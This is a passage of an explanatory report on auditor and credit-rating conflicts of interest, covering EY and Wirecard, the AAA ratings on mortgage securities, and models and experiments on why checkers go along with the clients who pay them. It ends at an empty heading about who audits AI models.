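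### What the inquiries found

A German parliamentary committee of inquiry appointed Martin Wambach, an auditor at Rödl & Partner, to examine EY's work. His team went through EY's files and reported in April 2021. The committee had to keep the report secret, but the newspaper Handelsblatt published it that November.

Wambach found that EY had not adequately followed up signs of possible fraud or fully applied professional standards. On important points, EY had accepted what Wirecard's managers told it orally. Its failure to get reliable confirmation of the trustee balances was part of this pattern. An oversight by a junior member of staff might explain a single missing letter, but it less easily explains why a team would accept weak evidence about the most profitable part of a business for several years.

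APAS, which supervises Germany's auditors, took until April 2023 to find that EY had breached its professional duties in its audits for 2016 to 2018. It fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies, which include listed companies, banks and insurers. It also fined five auditors between €23,000 and €300,000. EY could keep its existing clients, though some, including Commerzbank, had decided to leave.

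The fine was tiny compared with the investors' losses and EY's income in Germany. The ban was probably the heavier penalty, since a large audit firm needs to replace the clients that leave it. The head of APAS, Ralf Bose, told the parliamentary committee that he had bought and sold Wirecard shares in the spring of 2020, while APAS was looking into EY's audits, and he soon lost his job. In 2021, before APAS ruled, parliament passed a reform law that tightened auditor rotation and raised the caps on auditors' liability.

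### Deception, carelessness or capture?

EY says it was deceived. In June 2020 it called the affair "an elaborate and sophisticated fraud" involving several parties around the world, and said that even very thorough audit procedures might not uncover this kind of collusion. Its global chairman, Carmine Di Sibio, later told clients that the firm regretted not having found the fraud sooner. EY has also stressed that its auditors exposed the fraud when they refused to accept the Philippine confirmations.

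Much of this is true. People forged documents, a trustee wrote false letters and at least one bank employee seems to have helped. Other professionals with money or reputations at stake missed the fraud too. If the Philippine papers had been the only false ones, EY would have a good defence, because it caught them within months.

The defence is much weaker for Singapore, where the forgers had to fool only auditors who never asked the bank. Asking OCBC was an ordinary check, and nothing suggests that the forgers controlled its replies. By the earlier test for telling these explanations apart, deception explains at most part of why EY certified the 2016 to 2018 accounts.

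It is harder to say whether the rest was carelessness or capture, and the size of the fee doesn't settle the question. Wirecard paid EY a yearly audit fee in the low millions of euros, far less than Enron paid Andersen. That was little for a firm of EY's size and not enough to transform the career of everyone involved. No e-mails comparable to Andersen's have shown that the EY team auditing Wirecard overruled specialists who had rejected the company's accounting.

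Auditors can also be captured in other ways. EY had a long relationship with Wirecard, a celebrated German technology company, and each clean opinion made the next one harder to refuse. An auditor who found in 2019 that the cash was missing would have had to explain why EY had accepted it in 2017 and 2018. That is a strong motive not to look, and it grows with each audit even if the fee stays the same.

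The best evidence for capture is how EY reacted to warnings. To its credit, EY investigated when its own employee reported a suspected fraud and an attempted bribe, but it let a Wirecard executive end the investigation and then continued to trust Wirecard's documents. APAS reported its suspicions of deliberate wrongdoing to Munich prosecutors in 2020, although the 2023 sanctions were for breaches of professional duty, which do not require intent.

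Most likely, Wirecard deceived EY, EY's carelessness made the deception easy, and after 2016 some of that carelessness had become unwillingness to look. The last part is inferred from EY's conduct, and proving it would take testimony or internal messages. A court may yet hear such evidence.

### The court cases in late 2026

The trial of Braun and two other former Wirecard managers began in Munich in December 2022. None of the three worked for EY. Prosecutors accuse them of inventing billions of euros in revenue and falsifying the accounts. Moechel reports that they face up to 15 years in prison. One of them, Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran Wirecard's business in Dubai, has testified for the prosecution and confirmed the main charges. Marsalek fled in 2020 and is hiding in Russia.

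The Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard* (2026) reported that the court plans to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, after more than 300 days of hearings. Braun wants a full day to speak first, according to Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026). The judges have warned that they may also confiscate what the defendants earned from the fraud, which is almost €39 million in Braun's case.

Investors have little hope of recovering their losses from Braun, whose fortune was mostly in Wirecard shares, so they have concentrated on EY, which is solvent. Thousands of them joined a model case in Bavaria, in which one court settles the questions that many lawsuits share. Schebitz (2026) explains in *Wirecard* that the court's answers bind all the linked suits, so investors don't each have to prove the same facts.

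In February 2025 the Bavarian court ruled that the claims against EY did not belong in this procedure, which covered false information given to the capital market. According to *Wirecard-Skandal* (Knauth, 2026), the judges reasoned that Wirecard's managers, not EY, had published the false accounts and EY's opinions on them. The model claimant and 1,076 other investors appealed, but Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld the ruling against all of them in October 2026.

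The judges did not decide whether EY had audited properly. Investors can still sue EY for breaching its duties as an auditor, but only outside the model case. Some of their lawyers nevertheless welcomed the ruling because they can now ask the courts to resume individual suits that had been on hold, according to *BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026). Wirecard's insolvency administrator, Michael Jaffé, sued EY separately in 2023 for €1.5 billion on behalf of the company's creditors.

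## Why did rating agencies give top grades to securities that failed?

Unlike Andersen and EY, which approved false accounts, the credit rating agencies made bad forecasts. Before 2008, the three largest, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, were far too optimistic about thousands of bonds backed by American home loans. Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of these bonds between 2000 and 2007, according to *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, a staff report for the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the crisis.

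The panel's chairman, Angelides (2010), called Moody's a "Triple-A factory". In 2006, Moody's gave its top grade, AAA, to 9,029 mortgage securities worth $869 billion, or more than 30 securities every working day. It later downgraded 83% of them. When Angelides spoke, only four American corporations had a AAA grade from Moody's.

In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009) count 36,346 downgrades by Moody's in 2007 and 2008 among bonds backed by pools of loans and other debts. Nearly a third of the downgraded bonds had been rated AAA. Many of the downgraded mortgage bonds eventually repaid most of what they owed, but buyers of AAA bonds had paid for near-certain repayment.

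### How risky loans became AAA bonds

A bank would gather several thousand mortgages into a pool and sell bonds repaid from the homeowners' monthly payments. The bonds came in layers, called tranches, and losses reached the lowest layer first. Suppose a pool holds $100 million of loans, and the bank sells $80 million of senior bonds, $12 million of the next layer, $3 million of the one below that and $5 million of the bottom layer. If the pool loses $4 million, the bottom investors bear all of it. If it loses $10 million, the two lowest layers lose everything and the layer above them loses $2 million. The senior investors lose nothing until losses pass $20 million, which would happen, for example, if more than 40% of the borrowers defaulted and each default cost half the loan.

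A pool of risky loans can support a safe bond if the cushion beneath it, which absorbs losses first, is thick enough. The rating agency decided how thick the cushion had to be for a AAA rating. AAA bonds paid the lowest interest, so the bank made more money by selling more of the pool as AAA. It therefore wanted the thinnest cushion the agency would accept.

The $3 million layer, which might get a BBB grade, was harder to sell. Banks bought such layers from many pools, combined them in a new pool called a collateralized debt obligation (CDO), and cut that into tranches too. Much of a CDO could also get a AAA grade, even if every bond in the CDO was rated BBB.

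Whether a CDO tranche backed by BBB bonds deserved a AAA rating depended on how likely the bonds were to fail together. Suppose a CDO holds 100 of them, each with a 10% chance of becoming worthless, and its AAA tranche loses money only if more than 30 fail. If the failures are independent, about 10 will fail, and the chance of more than 30 is below one in a million. If the bonds all fail or survive together, because they all depend on national house prices, the chance that more than 30 fail is 10%. Each bond is equally risky in both cases, and only the assumed correlation differs. Nobody could estimate that correlation with much confidence from past data, because American house prices had not fallen sharply nationwide for decades.

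### Who paid for ratings, and who had to use them

Rating agencies originally charged investors, who subscribed to their publications. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. One explanation is that photocopiers let investors share ratings without paying for them. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, cite the economist Lawrence White's observation that the change coincided with the spread of cheap copying.

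Around the same time, ratings acquired legal force. In 1975 the SEC began to recognise certain agencies as Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations, whose grades counted in regulation. Banks and insurers could hold less capital against highly rated bonds, and some institutions could buy only investment-grade bonds (BBB or better). By June 2008 at least 44 SEC rules used ratings. Private contracts relied on them too, and the documents for a CDO typically made the sale conditional on particular grades from named agencies.

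The law professor Frank Partnoy calls this official status a "regulatory license". In his view, an agency sells issuers access to regulated buyers, and a rating provides that access even if it carries little information about risk. This weakens the gatekeeper theory, because a AAA grade still had legal value to a bank or pension fund that doubted it.

The agencies' official status also helped keep newcomers out. According to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the report of a U.S. Senate inquiry, the three big agencies by some accounts issued about 98% of all ratings and took 90% of the revenue. Their combined revenue rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007. The chairman of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which ran the inquiry, told a hearing that most of the increase came from rating complex products.

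### How shopping raises grades without a lie

Rating shopping means asking several agencies for a provisional grade and hiring the most generous. It can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest.

Suppose three agencies each estimate how safe a bond is. Their errors are independent, average zero and follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation, σ. An issuer who picks an agency at random gets an unbiased estimate. An issuer who asks all three and publishes the highest gets an estimate that is, on average, too high by

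3σ / (2√π) ≈ 0.85σ

With two agencies the figure is σ/√π, or about 0.56σ. The effect on a pass mark can be larger than this suggests. If a bond's true quality is one standard deviation below the AAA line, a single agency would wrongly put it above the line 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of three agencies would do so is 1 − 0.84³, or about 40%.

Issuers gain more from shopping for ratings when the agencies disagree more. If the agencies share most of their errors because they use similar data and models, the issuer gains less by asking several of them. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so at ρ = 0.75 it falls from 0.85σ to 0.42σ. Shopping works better for complex securities than for simple ones, partly because honest analysts disagree more about complex ones. Investors could have corrected for the bias if they had known how many agencies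 the issuer had asked, but they usually saw only the published grades.

Issuers of ordinary corporate bonds find it hard to shop for a better rating, because Moody's and S&P rate almost all such bonds sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays, and can work from the company's published accounts. But an agency needs the bank's cooperation to rate a mortgage pool or a collateralized debt obligation (CDO). Banks could run the agencies' software before asking for a CDO rating, and an agency that refused the desired grade typically lost the fee or got only a small payment.

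The agencies could also respond to the competition by becoming more lenient. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that tranches rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those with a single AAA rating. If issuers had only been shopping for ratings, the tranches with two should have been safer, because both agencies would have had to make the same mistake. The result suggests that each agency was loosening its judgement to match the other's.

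The evidence is mixed. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that among CDOs backed by mortgage bonds and similar debts, tranches with only one rating, especially from S&P, had suffered more downgrades by January 2008, which is what we would expect if issuers shopped for ratings. The two papers cover different securities and measure different outcomes, and both practices probably occurred.

### What the agencies' staff wrote

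The exhibits from the subcommittee's hearing, also titled *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010), include many internal e-mails. In 2004 an S&P employee reported that the firm had lost a huge mortgage deal to Moody's because S&P had demanded a much larger cushion against losses. That August another employee wrote about a meeting to discuss adjusting the criteria for some CDOs because of the "ongoing threat of losing deals". But another S&P e-mail warned that "screwing with criteria" to win business put the whole firm at risk.

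After the downgrades began, a Moody's manager said anonymously that the errors made the firm look incompetent, or as if it had "sold our soul to the devil for revenue", or a bit of both. The subcommittee quoted the remark in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*.

SEC examiners found perhaps the most famous message, in which an analyst wrote that she thought her firm's model missed half of a deal's risk but that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate ...". Griffin and Tang (2009) note in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* that the examiners had more than two million e-mails and that only a few were embarrassing. S&P's president told Congress that the SEC had found no evidence that the firm compromised its standards to please issuers.

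An S&P memorandum of July 2004 gave the firm's Client Value Managers, who looked after commercial relationships with issuers, a role in discussing the rating criteria. Because the memorandum set out company procedure, it is stronger evidence than a handful of lurid messages, which can't show how a typical deal got its grade.

### What happened when the payer or the competition changed

Moody's began charging issuers for bond ratings in 1970, while S&P still charged investors until July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses this difference as a natural experiment, comparing the two agencies' grades for the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's grades were higher than S&P's while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P also began charging issuers, its grades rose until the difference disappeared.

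Ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this lowered the interest rate by about a tenth of a percentage point and saved an issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

Because both agencies rated the same bonds, a change in the economy or in the quality of borrowers cannot easily explain the result. S&P's grades rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in larger fees, or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade. S&P may have been too strict before, so the higher grades could have been more accurate, but a general improvement in accuracy would not be limited to those bonds.

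Becker and Milbourn studied whether Moody's and S&P behaved differently where they faced more competition from Fitch. Fitch had long been a minor agency, but it grew quickly from the late 1990s. In the median industry, it issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its share grew faster in some industries than in others, so the researchers could compare how the two larger agencies behaved across industries.

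As Fitch gained market share, the established rating agencies gave higher grades, and those grades became less closely related to the interest rates that investors demanded. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. In industries where Fitch had a small share, companies rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those rated investment grade. Where Fitch had a large share, they were only 2.2 times as likely. Becker and Milbourn favor the explanation that a good reputation brings in less future profit when there are more competitors, so an agency has less reason to protect it.

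Becker and Milbourn checked whether Fitch had simply grown fastest in industries where default was hard to predict. They found that accounting ratios predicted default no worse where Fitch was strong. The link they reported between Fitch's market share and ratings is still disputed. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no link when they allowed for other industry characteristics that might affect both. Neither paper covers mortgage securities, where Fitch was already well established, so neither is direct evidence of what went wrong in 2006.

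### Departures from the agencies' own models

The most direct evidence that an agency bends its rules for clients would be a gap between its model's results and the ratings it publishes. In the 2012 version of their paper, Griffin and Tang looked for such a gap in 916 CDOs that one of the three big agencies had rated. For each deal, they compared the share that qualified as AAA under the agency's model with the share that the agency graded AAA.

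The AAA share the agency allowed was often far from the share its model supported. In the 2009 draft of their paper, Griffin and Tang report that 84% of the agency's adjustments favoured the issuer, and that on average they added 12.1 percentage points to the AAA share. The adjustments were largest for the fifth of deals with the lowest model results, where the model supported a AAA share of 42.6% and the agency allowed 69.4%. The agency made almost no change for the fifth with the highest results.

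Griffin and Tang tested several good reasons analysts might have had to depart from the model, which cannot capture everything about a deal. These reasons, including the experience of the CDO's manager and whether the deal had insurance, did not explain the adjustments. The deals with the largest adjustments also suffered the worst downgrades later, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the analysts had been adding useful knowledge.

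Griffin and Tang also found that, before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's default standard for AA, one grade lower. After accounting for both problems, they conclude that the average AAA tranche had enough protection against losses for only a BBB grade.

Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured debt ratings*, examined whether agencies gave better grades to the issuers that brought them the most business, using 672 deals from 1999 to 2011 with good data on the underlying loans. To compare whole deals, they converted each tranche's grade into the extra interest investors typically demanded at that grade, then averaged across the deal. They controlled for late payments on the loans, cash reserves, guarantees and the identity of the issuer.

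Issuers that gave an agency one standard deviation more business got deal ratings better by 41% of the average. The pattern held at all three agencies. It was stronger for deals from the boom years of 2004 to 2006 and for complicated deals with many tranches, where outsiders would find leniency harder to spot.

Leniency may attract business as well as result from it, because an issuer who shops around will give more business to the most lenient agency. That would still be a conflict of interest, but the issuer would be exploiting existing leniency. Of the 672 deals, 620 were European, so the effect may be a different size for American subprime mortgages.

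### Were the models simply wrong?

The agencies argue that their mistakes were honest. Moody's chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, told the Senate that the firm was "certainly not satisfied" with how its ratings had performed (*Testimony of Raymond W. McDaniel*). Moody's also said it had raised its loss expectations and the cushions it required by about 30% between 2003 and 2006, and had warned the market about worsening lending standards. S&P's president said virtually no one had anticipated what happened.

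There is a good case that the top grades were honest mistakes. Small changes in the assumed correlation or in house prices could turn a safe CDO into a terrible one, and mortgage fraud made the loans look better than they were. The banks that built the securities also kept many of them. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Merrill Lynch's top managers were surprised to learn how much supposedly "super-safe" mortgage debt their firm still held. Bankers who knew the grades were false would probably have sold more of this debt.

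Even without favouring issuers, an agency that followed its model exactly would have given top grades to a great deal of debt that later collapsed. For the deals that the agency studied by Griffin and Tang adjusted most, the unadjusted model still supported a AAA share of over 40%.

In its 2020 paper *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal*, the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, defends the issuer-pays model partly on the ground that higher-rated mortgage securities and CDOs defaulted less often over the following ten years. But a deal's junior tranches take losses before its senior ones, so the senior tranches could hardly default more often, and ranking them correctly was easy. Investors also needed to know whether a AAA mortgage bond was as safe as a AAA company, and it usually wasn't.

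Honest error also doesn't easily explain why the adjustments favoured issuers so consistently, or why better clients got better grades. At one agency, the team that monitored CDOs after their sale calculated their risks more accurately than the team that had rated them, but the agency seems to have ignored the monitoring team's signals to downgrade.

Bad models and bad incentives are not entirely separate explanations, because incentives affect which errors people look for. An analyst who finds that a model is too strict can help the agency win deals, while one who finds that it is too lenient will lose it business. After a few years, the remaining errors will mostly favour issuers, even if nobody signs a rating they believe to be false. Wrong models probably caused most of the damage, and the agencies' incentives probably explain much of why the models stayed wrong.

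### Issuer-pays in 2026

Issuers still pay for most ratings, and the same three agencies still lead the market. In 2010 Congress told federal regulators to remove references to credit ratings from their rules, which reduced the agencies' official role without ending it. Congress also had the SEC study a system for assigning agencies to deals centrally, but the SEC never adopted one. Smaller agencies such as KBRA and Morningstar DBRS have taken much of the business of rating mortgage securities, which gives issuers more agencies to choose from when they shop for a favorable rating.

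The pandemic tested the ratings of collateralized loan obligations (CLOs), which are CDOs made of loans to companies. Griffin and Nickerson (2020) found in *Are CLO Collateral and Tranche Ratings Disconnected?* that Moody's and S&P downgraded about 25% of the debt in these pools between March and August 2020, but only 2% of the CLO tranches by value. Some gap is normal because tranches are designed to withstand some deterioration in the loans. But they found no support for several innocent explanations, such as CLOs having built up extra cushions before the pandemic. The downturn was short, however, and the senior tranches survived it without being severely tested.

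The problem takes a new form in private credit, which is lending by investment funds and other firms outside the banks and the public bond market. American life insurers have invested heavily in it. Many of these loans have private ratings that only the borrower, the investors and their regulators see, so outsiders can't compare the grades with market prices or another agency's opinion, as researchers did for the bonds of the 1970s.

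Investors may not want strict ratings either. State regulators use ratings to decide how much capital an insurer must hold, so a generous grade saves money for the insurer as well as the borrower. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found signs of this in corporate bonds. Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields, which would help its customers buy riskier bonds without holding more capital. Charging investors instead of borrowers does not remove the pressure for high grades if the rules reward investors for them too.

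The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which coordinates the state regulators, long accepted most agency ratings automatically. Since January 2026, its analysts have been able to challenge ratings they consider unreasonable.

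## Which incentives did the three failures share?

Similar business arrangements were behind three very different mistakes. Andersen approved accounting that its own specialists rejected, EY failed to make a simple check, and the rating agencies relied on models that were too optimistic.

| | Andersen at Enron | EY at Wirecard | Agencies rating mortgage securities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the checker? | Enron | Wirecard | The bank selling the bonds, often after comparing provisional grades |
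| Who paid? | Enron, about $52 million in 2000 | Wirecard, an audit fee in the low millions of euros a year | The same bank |
| What else did the checker sell the client? | Consulting and tax work, including advice on the Raptors | Nothing known on Andersen's scale | Mostly more ratings |
| Who supplied the evidence? | Enron | Wirecard and its trustee | The bank |
| Who watched the checker? | Other accounting firms, through peer review, and the SEC | APAS, from 2016 | The SEC, which had little power to inspect agencies before 2007 |

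In all three cases, the company that wanted approval chose the checker, paid it and supplied most of the evidence. The company could also hire a different checker if the first one refused to approve it.

### When going along with a client pays

An auditor's first year with a client is expensive because its staff have to learn how the company keeps its books. Later audits cost less. A rival would have to pay for the same learning, so the existing auditor can charge more than its own costs and still be cheaper. The future profit it expects from keeping the client is called the client rent.

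Audit firms bidding for a new client know that later years can be profitable, and may undercut each other until the winner loses money in the first year. Over the whole relationship, the auditor may earn only a normal return. But by the time a dispute over the accounts comes up, the auditor has already taken the early loss, and refusing to sign puts all the remaining profit at risk.

*Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) argues that auditors also have a reason not to approve false accounts, because their other clients may leave if they find out. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, explain that the profit from these clients acts as a "collateral bond" against cheating. A large firm has more to lose than a small one, so DeAngelo expected large firms to be more independent.

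Her argument leads to a simple condition. Going along with a client's false accounts pays when

F > p × (D + R)

Here F is the client rent, p is the chance of exposure, D is the damages and fines the auditor would then pay, and R is the profit it would lose from other clients.

Suppose a client brings in $10 million of profit a year and the auditor expects to keep it for seven more years. With future profits discounted at 5% a year, F is

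$10 million × (1 − 1.05⁻⁷) / 0.05 ≈ $57.9 million

If the chance of exposure is 5%, and exposure would cost the auditor $500 million in total, the expected loss is $25 million. The auditor would still come out about $33 million ahead by going along. Going along would stop being profitable if the chance of exposure rose above 11.6% or the cost of exposure rose above about $1.16 billion.

These figures are invented, and they assume that a client always leaves when the auditor says no. But leaving also hurts the client, which has to find a new auditor and teach it the business. This is why Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez describe the two sides as locked into a bilateral monopoly. If the client might be bluffing, the auditor should multiply F by the chance that the client would leave. In this example, going along still pays if that chance is above 43%.

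Simunic and Stein also pointed out that, as of 1986, nobody had shown empirically that audits get much cheaper with experience of a client, and they thought DeAngelo had paid too little attention to why companies might want a strict auditor. The basic trade-off still holds despite both objections, because an auditor can earn a good profit from a client in other ways, such as by selling it consulting.

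The numbers are harder to fit to Andersen. Enron's $52 million was less than 1% of the firm's revenue, so that revenue must have been more than $5 billion a year. If a tenth of it was profit, losing three years of profit would cost about $1.4 billion, enough to make going along a bad bet even with a 5% chance of exposure. Andersen's leaders may have thought exposure less likely than that, or expected the firm to survive it. The second belief would have been reasonable. Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez doubt that any large audit firm has ever left the market purely because it lost its reputation. Alternatively, the decision-makers may have had different interests from the firm, or may never have done this calculation.

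### A bad bet for the firm can be a good one for a partner

Suppose exposure would cost the firm $2 billion, and the chance of exposure is still 5%. The expected loss is $100 million, well above the $57.9 million client rent, so the firm should refuse to sign.

Now suppose the firm has 1,000 partners who share its losses equally, while the partner in charge of this client personally receives 5% of the profit from it. Refusing would cost that partner $2.9 million, while their share of the firm's expected loss is only $100,000. The partner also risks their licence and career, but at a 5% chance of exposure they would have to value these at about $56 million for refusing to be the better choice.

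We would therefore expect auditors to be most lenient with the clients that matter most to their local office. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, tested this with 6,747 American companies that the biggest accounting firms audited in 1996. They estimated that each firm's largest client accounted for less than 0.2% of its national audit business, while the average client accounted for about 8% of the audit business of the local office that handled it.

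Reynolds and Francis then looked at 2,439 companies that were losing money or running short of cash. An auditor who seriously doubts that a company can survive another year must say so publicly in a going-concern warning. Companies hate these warnings, and some change auditors after receiving one. But an office's most important clients were more likely to get a warning than its smaller clients. Across a wider group of companies, important clients also had less freedom to shape their profits through accounting estimates. Reynolds and Francis concluded that fear of lawsuits and reputational damage makes auditors stricter with important clients.

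This is good evidence against the idea that auditors generally sell their opinions to their biggest clients, but weaker evidence about cases like Enron. If a company goes bankrupt a few months after its auditor raised no doubts, everyone can see the mistake. The chance of exposure is therefore unusually high, and the inequality itself predicts that auditors will be strict. A misleading hedge, however, may stay hidden for years. Reynolds and Francis also had to estimate each client's importance from the logarithm of its sales, so a company with $10 billion in sales counts for less than one and a half times as much as one with $10 million.

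Andersen's Houston office may have been an exception. The accounting researchers Krishnan and Visvanathan found in 2009 that its clients used the leeway in accounting rules to make their profits look better more than clients of the other big firms' Houston offices did.

### Auditors who believe what suits them

The inequality describes an auditor who knows the accounts are false and weighs the odds of getting caught. Many auditors may never make that calculation, because they have persuaded themselves that the accounts are acceptable. Experiments by Moore and colleagues on private judgements help show how easily this can happen.

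In one experiment, 139 professional auditors read five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half were told that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half that they were working for a potential outside investor. Auditors working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. When the auditors gave their own view of the correct figures, those working for the company again leaned in its favour, but this difference was not statistically significant.

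An effect of eight percentage points is not huge, but the client was imaginary and the auditors did not have to justify their answers to anyone. They also had unusual reasons to be careful. All of them had recently moved from Arthur Andersen after its conviction, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

For a second experiment, Moore and colleagues recruited 112 people through newspaper advertisements and campus flyers, and put them in groups of four. Two people in each group negotiated the sale of a fictional company, and each had an agent to advise them. The agents first gave their advice openly, then privately told the researchers what they thought the company was really worth. They received a bonus if this private estimate came within $3 million of an expert panel's valuation.

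The experts had valued the company at $14 million. On average, the sellers' agents privately valued it at $17.6 million and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million, even though both groups had read the same information and were now rewarded for honesty. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their estimates averaged $4.2 million below the experts' valuation.

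Some agents received a flat fee, some earned more if their side got a better price, and some hoped that their client would reward them with future business. The type of incentive made no significant difference to their private valuations. In a third experiment, with another 112 people and only flat fees, it also made no significant difference whether agents had chatted with their clients or never met them. The sellers' agents still gave higher private valuations than the buyers' agents, $16.5 million against $11.3 million. When offered a bet on their own accuracy, 57% of the agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the experts, but only 25% were.

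Money may still matter. Each of these two experiments had only 56 agents, or about nine for each combination of role and treatment, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect. The agents had also first taken a side openly, which auditors are not supposed to do, and may have wanted their private answers to match. Most importantly, nobody faced punishment for fraud. Moore and colleagues acknowledge this, but doubt that punishment fully corrects the bias, because a lawsuit is more distant and less certain than an unhappy client.

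Self-deception can distort an auditor's calculation or replace it. In the earlier example, where exposure would cost $500 million, suppose the true chance of exposure is 15%. The expected loss is then $75 million, and going along with the client is a mistake. But an auditor who likes the client and trusts its managers may put the chance at 5%, calculate an expected loss of $25 million, and go along. An auditor who is convinced that the accounts are right will not do the calculation at all.

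### Are three scandals a biased sample?

Almost every listed company chooses its auditor, pays it and supplies its evidence, and most of these companies never have a failure like Enron's. If we study only failures, we can't tell whether the features they share caused them. Credit ratings offer a better test because the payer changed. Jiang and colleagues found that S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a category after it began charging issuers. Audits have no such natural comparison, and the gap between 29% and 21% in the experiment is some of the most direct evidence available. Both results suggest that working for a company biases judgements in its favour, though usually not by much.

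We also know only about the failures that somebody exposed, and often it isn't the auditors who expose them. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studied all the reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, and found that detection relied more on employees, journalists and industry regulators than on auditors, investors and the SEC. Reputation generally seemed to give people little incentive to expose fraud, except for journalists working on large cases.

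The three economists later used Andersen's collapse to estimate how much corporate fraud goes undetected. About a fifth of large listed American companies had been Andersen clients in 2001 and had to find new auditors. Those auditors had strong reasons to look for old problems, as did journalists and short sellers hoping to find the next Enron. Other companies also faced more suspicion, but less than Andersen's former clients did.

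Suppose Andersen's clients had committed fraud as often as everyone else's, and the extra scrutiny exposed all of it. Then

share of fraud normally found = (rate of fraud exposed at other companies) / (rate exposed at former Andersen clients)

For example, if investigators exposed fraud at 3% of former Andersen clients but only 1% of other companies, that would mean they normally find a third of all fraud.

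The economists compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, counting frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. They measured fraud in four ways, including corrected accounts and investor lawsuits, and estimated that 29% to 52% of fraud normally comes to light. Their preferred estimate, from the two measures best suited to the method, was 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%.

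The economists' assumption that Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than others has some support, though it may look odd after Enron. They checked eight measures for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that these clients were worse. They also repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the special scrutiny had faded, and found no difference between the groups. The assumption that the scrutiny exposed all fraud is surely too strong, but if it missed some, the share that normally comes to light is even lower.

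From these results, the economists estimated that about 10% of large American companies were committing securities fraud in an average year between 1998 and 2005. They used the word "fraud" loosely, because nearly all the cases settled without a court deciding whether anyone intended to deceive. Many of the cases, such as the auction house Sotheby's failure to tell shareholders that it was fixing prices, also had little to do with auditing. The economists estimated that 2.5% of large companies a year were committing serious misreporting that an auditor could detect.

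So Enron was part of a larger problem, but the figures are not evidence that most auditors are captured. In any one year, the great majority of large companies had no serious misreporting for an auditor to find. The economists' method also cannot distinguish auditors who missed a fraud from those who found it and kept quiet.

The estimate casts doubt on the base case's 5% chance of exposure. If a third of frauds come to light and each costs the auditor $500 million, the expected loss is $167 million and going along is a very bad bet. But a fraud can come to light without ruining the auditor, who may plausibly say that the client deceived everyone. The 5% figure would still hold if about one exposed fraud in seven brought the full penalty. In the base case, going along pays as long as that share stays below about 35%. How often the auditor takes the blame may therefore matter more to whether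 capture pays than how often frauds come to light.

More recent figures on how people find fraud look even worse for auditors. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries in which people defrauded the organisations they worked for. Tips exposed 43% of the cases, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Internal auditors found 15%, but outside auditors found only about 2%.

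Most of these cases involved theft, bribery or padded expenses, often in amounts too small to matter to the accounts as a whole, so the figures don't prove that audits fail. Only about 6% involved false financial statements, the main thing an outside auditor checks for. The frauds that outside auditors found were unusually large, with a median loss of more than $300,000. But according to ACFE, the cases involving false statements typically lasted two years, long enough for an auditor to have signed at least one set of accounts.

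### What only one case shows

Don Moore and Max Bazerman, two of the researchers behind the experiments, wrote in Fortune in 2012 that auditors want to keep a client happy mainly so they can keep the audit, sell other services, and perhaps get a job at the client later. Only the first motive, keeping the client's business, was clearly present in all three failures. Consulting played a large part at Enron, but EY and the rating agencies failed without anything similar.

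The inequality treats an auditor as one person making one decision, but in all three cases some of the checker's own staff had raised concerns, and commercial interests influenced what happened next. Enron got Carl Bass taken off its work. A Wirecard board member had EY's fraud investigation stopped. S&P included the managers who looked after issuers in discussions of its rating criteria. Wanting to keep clients can affect which colleagues a firm listens to, even if nobody decides to approve something false.

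In the Wirecard case, the auditor would also have had to admit that its earlier clean opinions were wrong. The base case assumes that an auditor who refuses to sign loses only the client, but one that has already approved false accounts may also face lawsuits over them. If those lawsuits would cost $200 million, keeping quiet is cheaper even when the client rent is zero, because its expected cost is only $25 million. A heavier penalty for past mistakes can therefore make an auditor more reluctant to reveal them.

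The rating agencies faced more direct competition than either auditor. A company usually keeps its auditor for years, but a bank could shop around on every deal. The agencies also had less business to lose from a damaged reputation than DeAngelo's argument suggests, because the legal value of a AAA grade did not depend on whether buyers trusted it.

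## Who audits AI models today, and on what terms?

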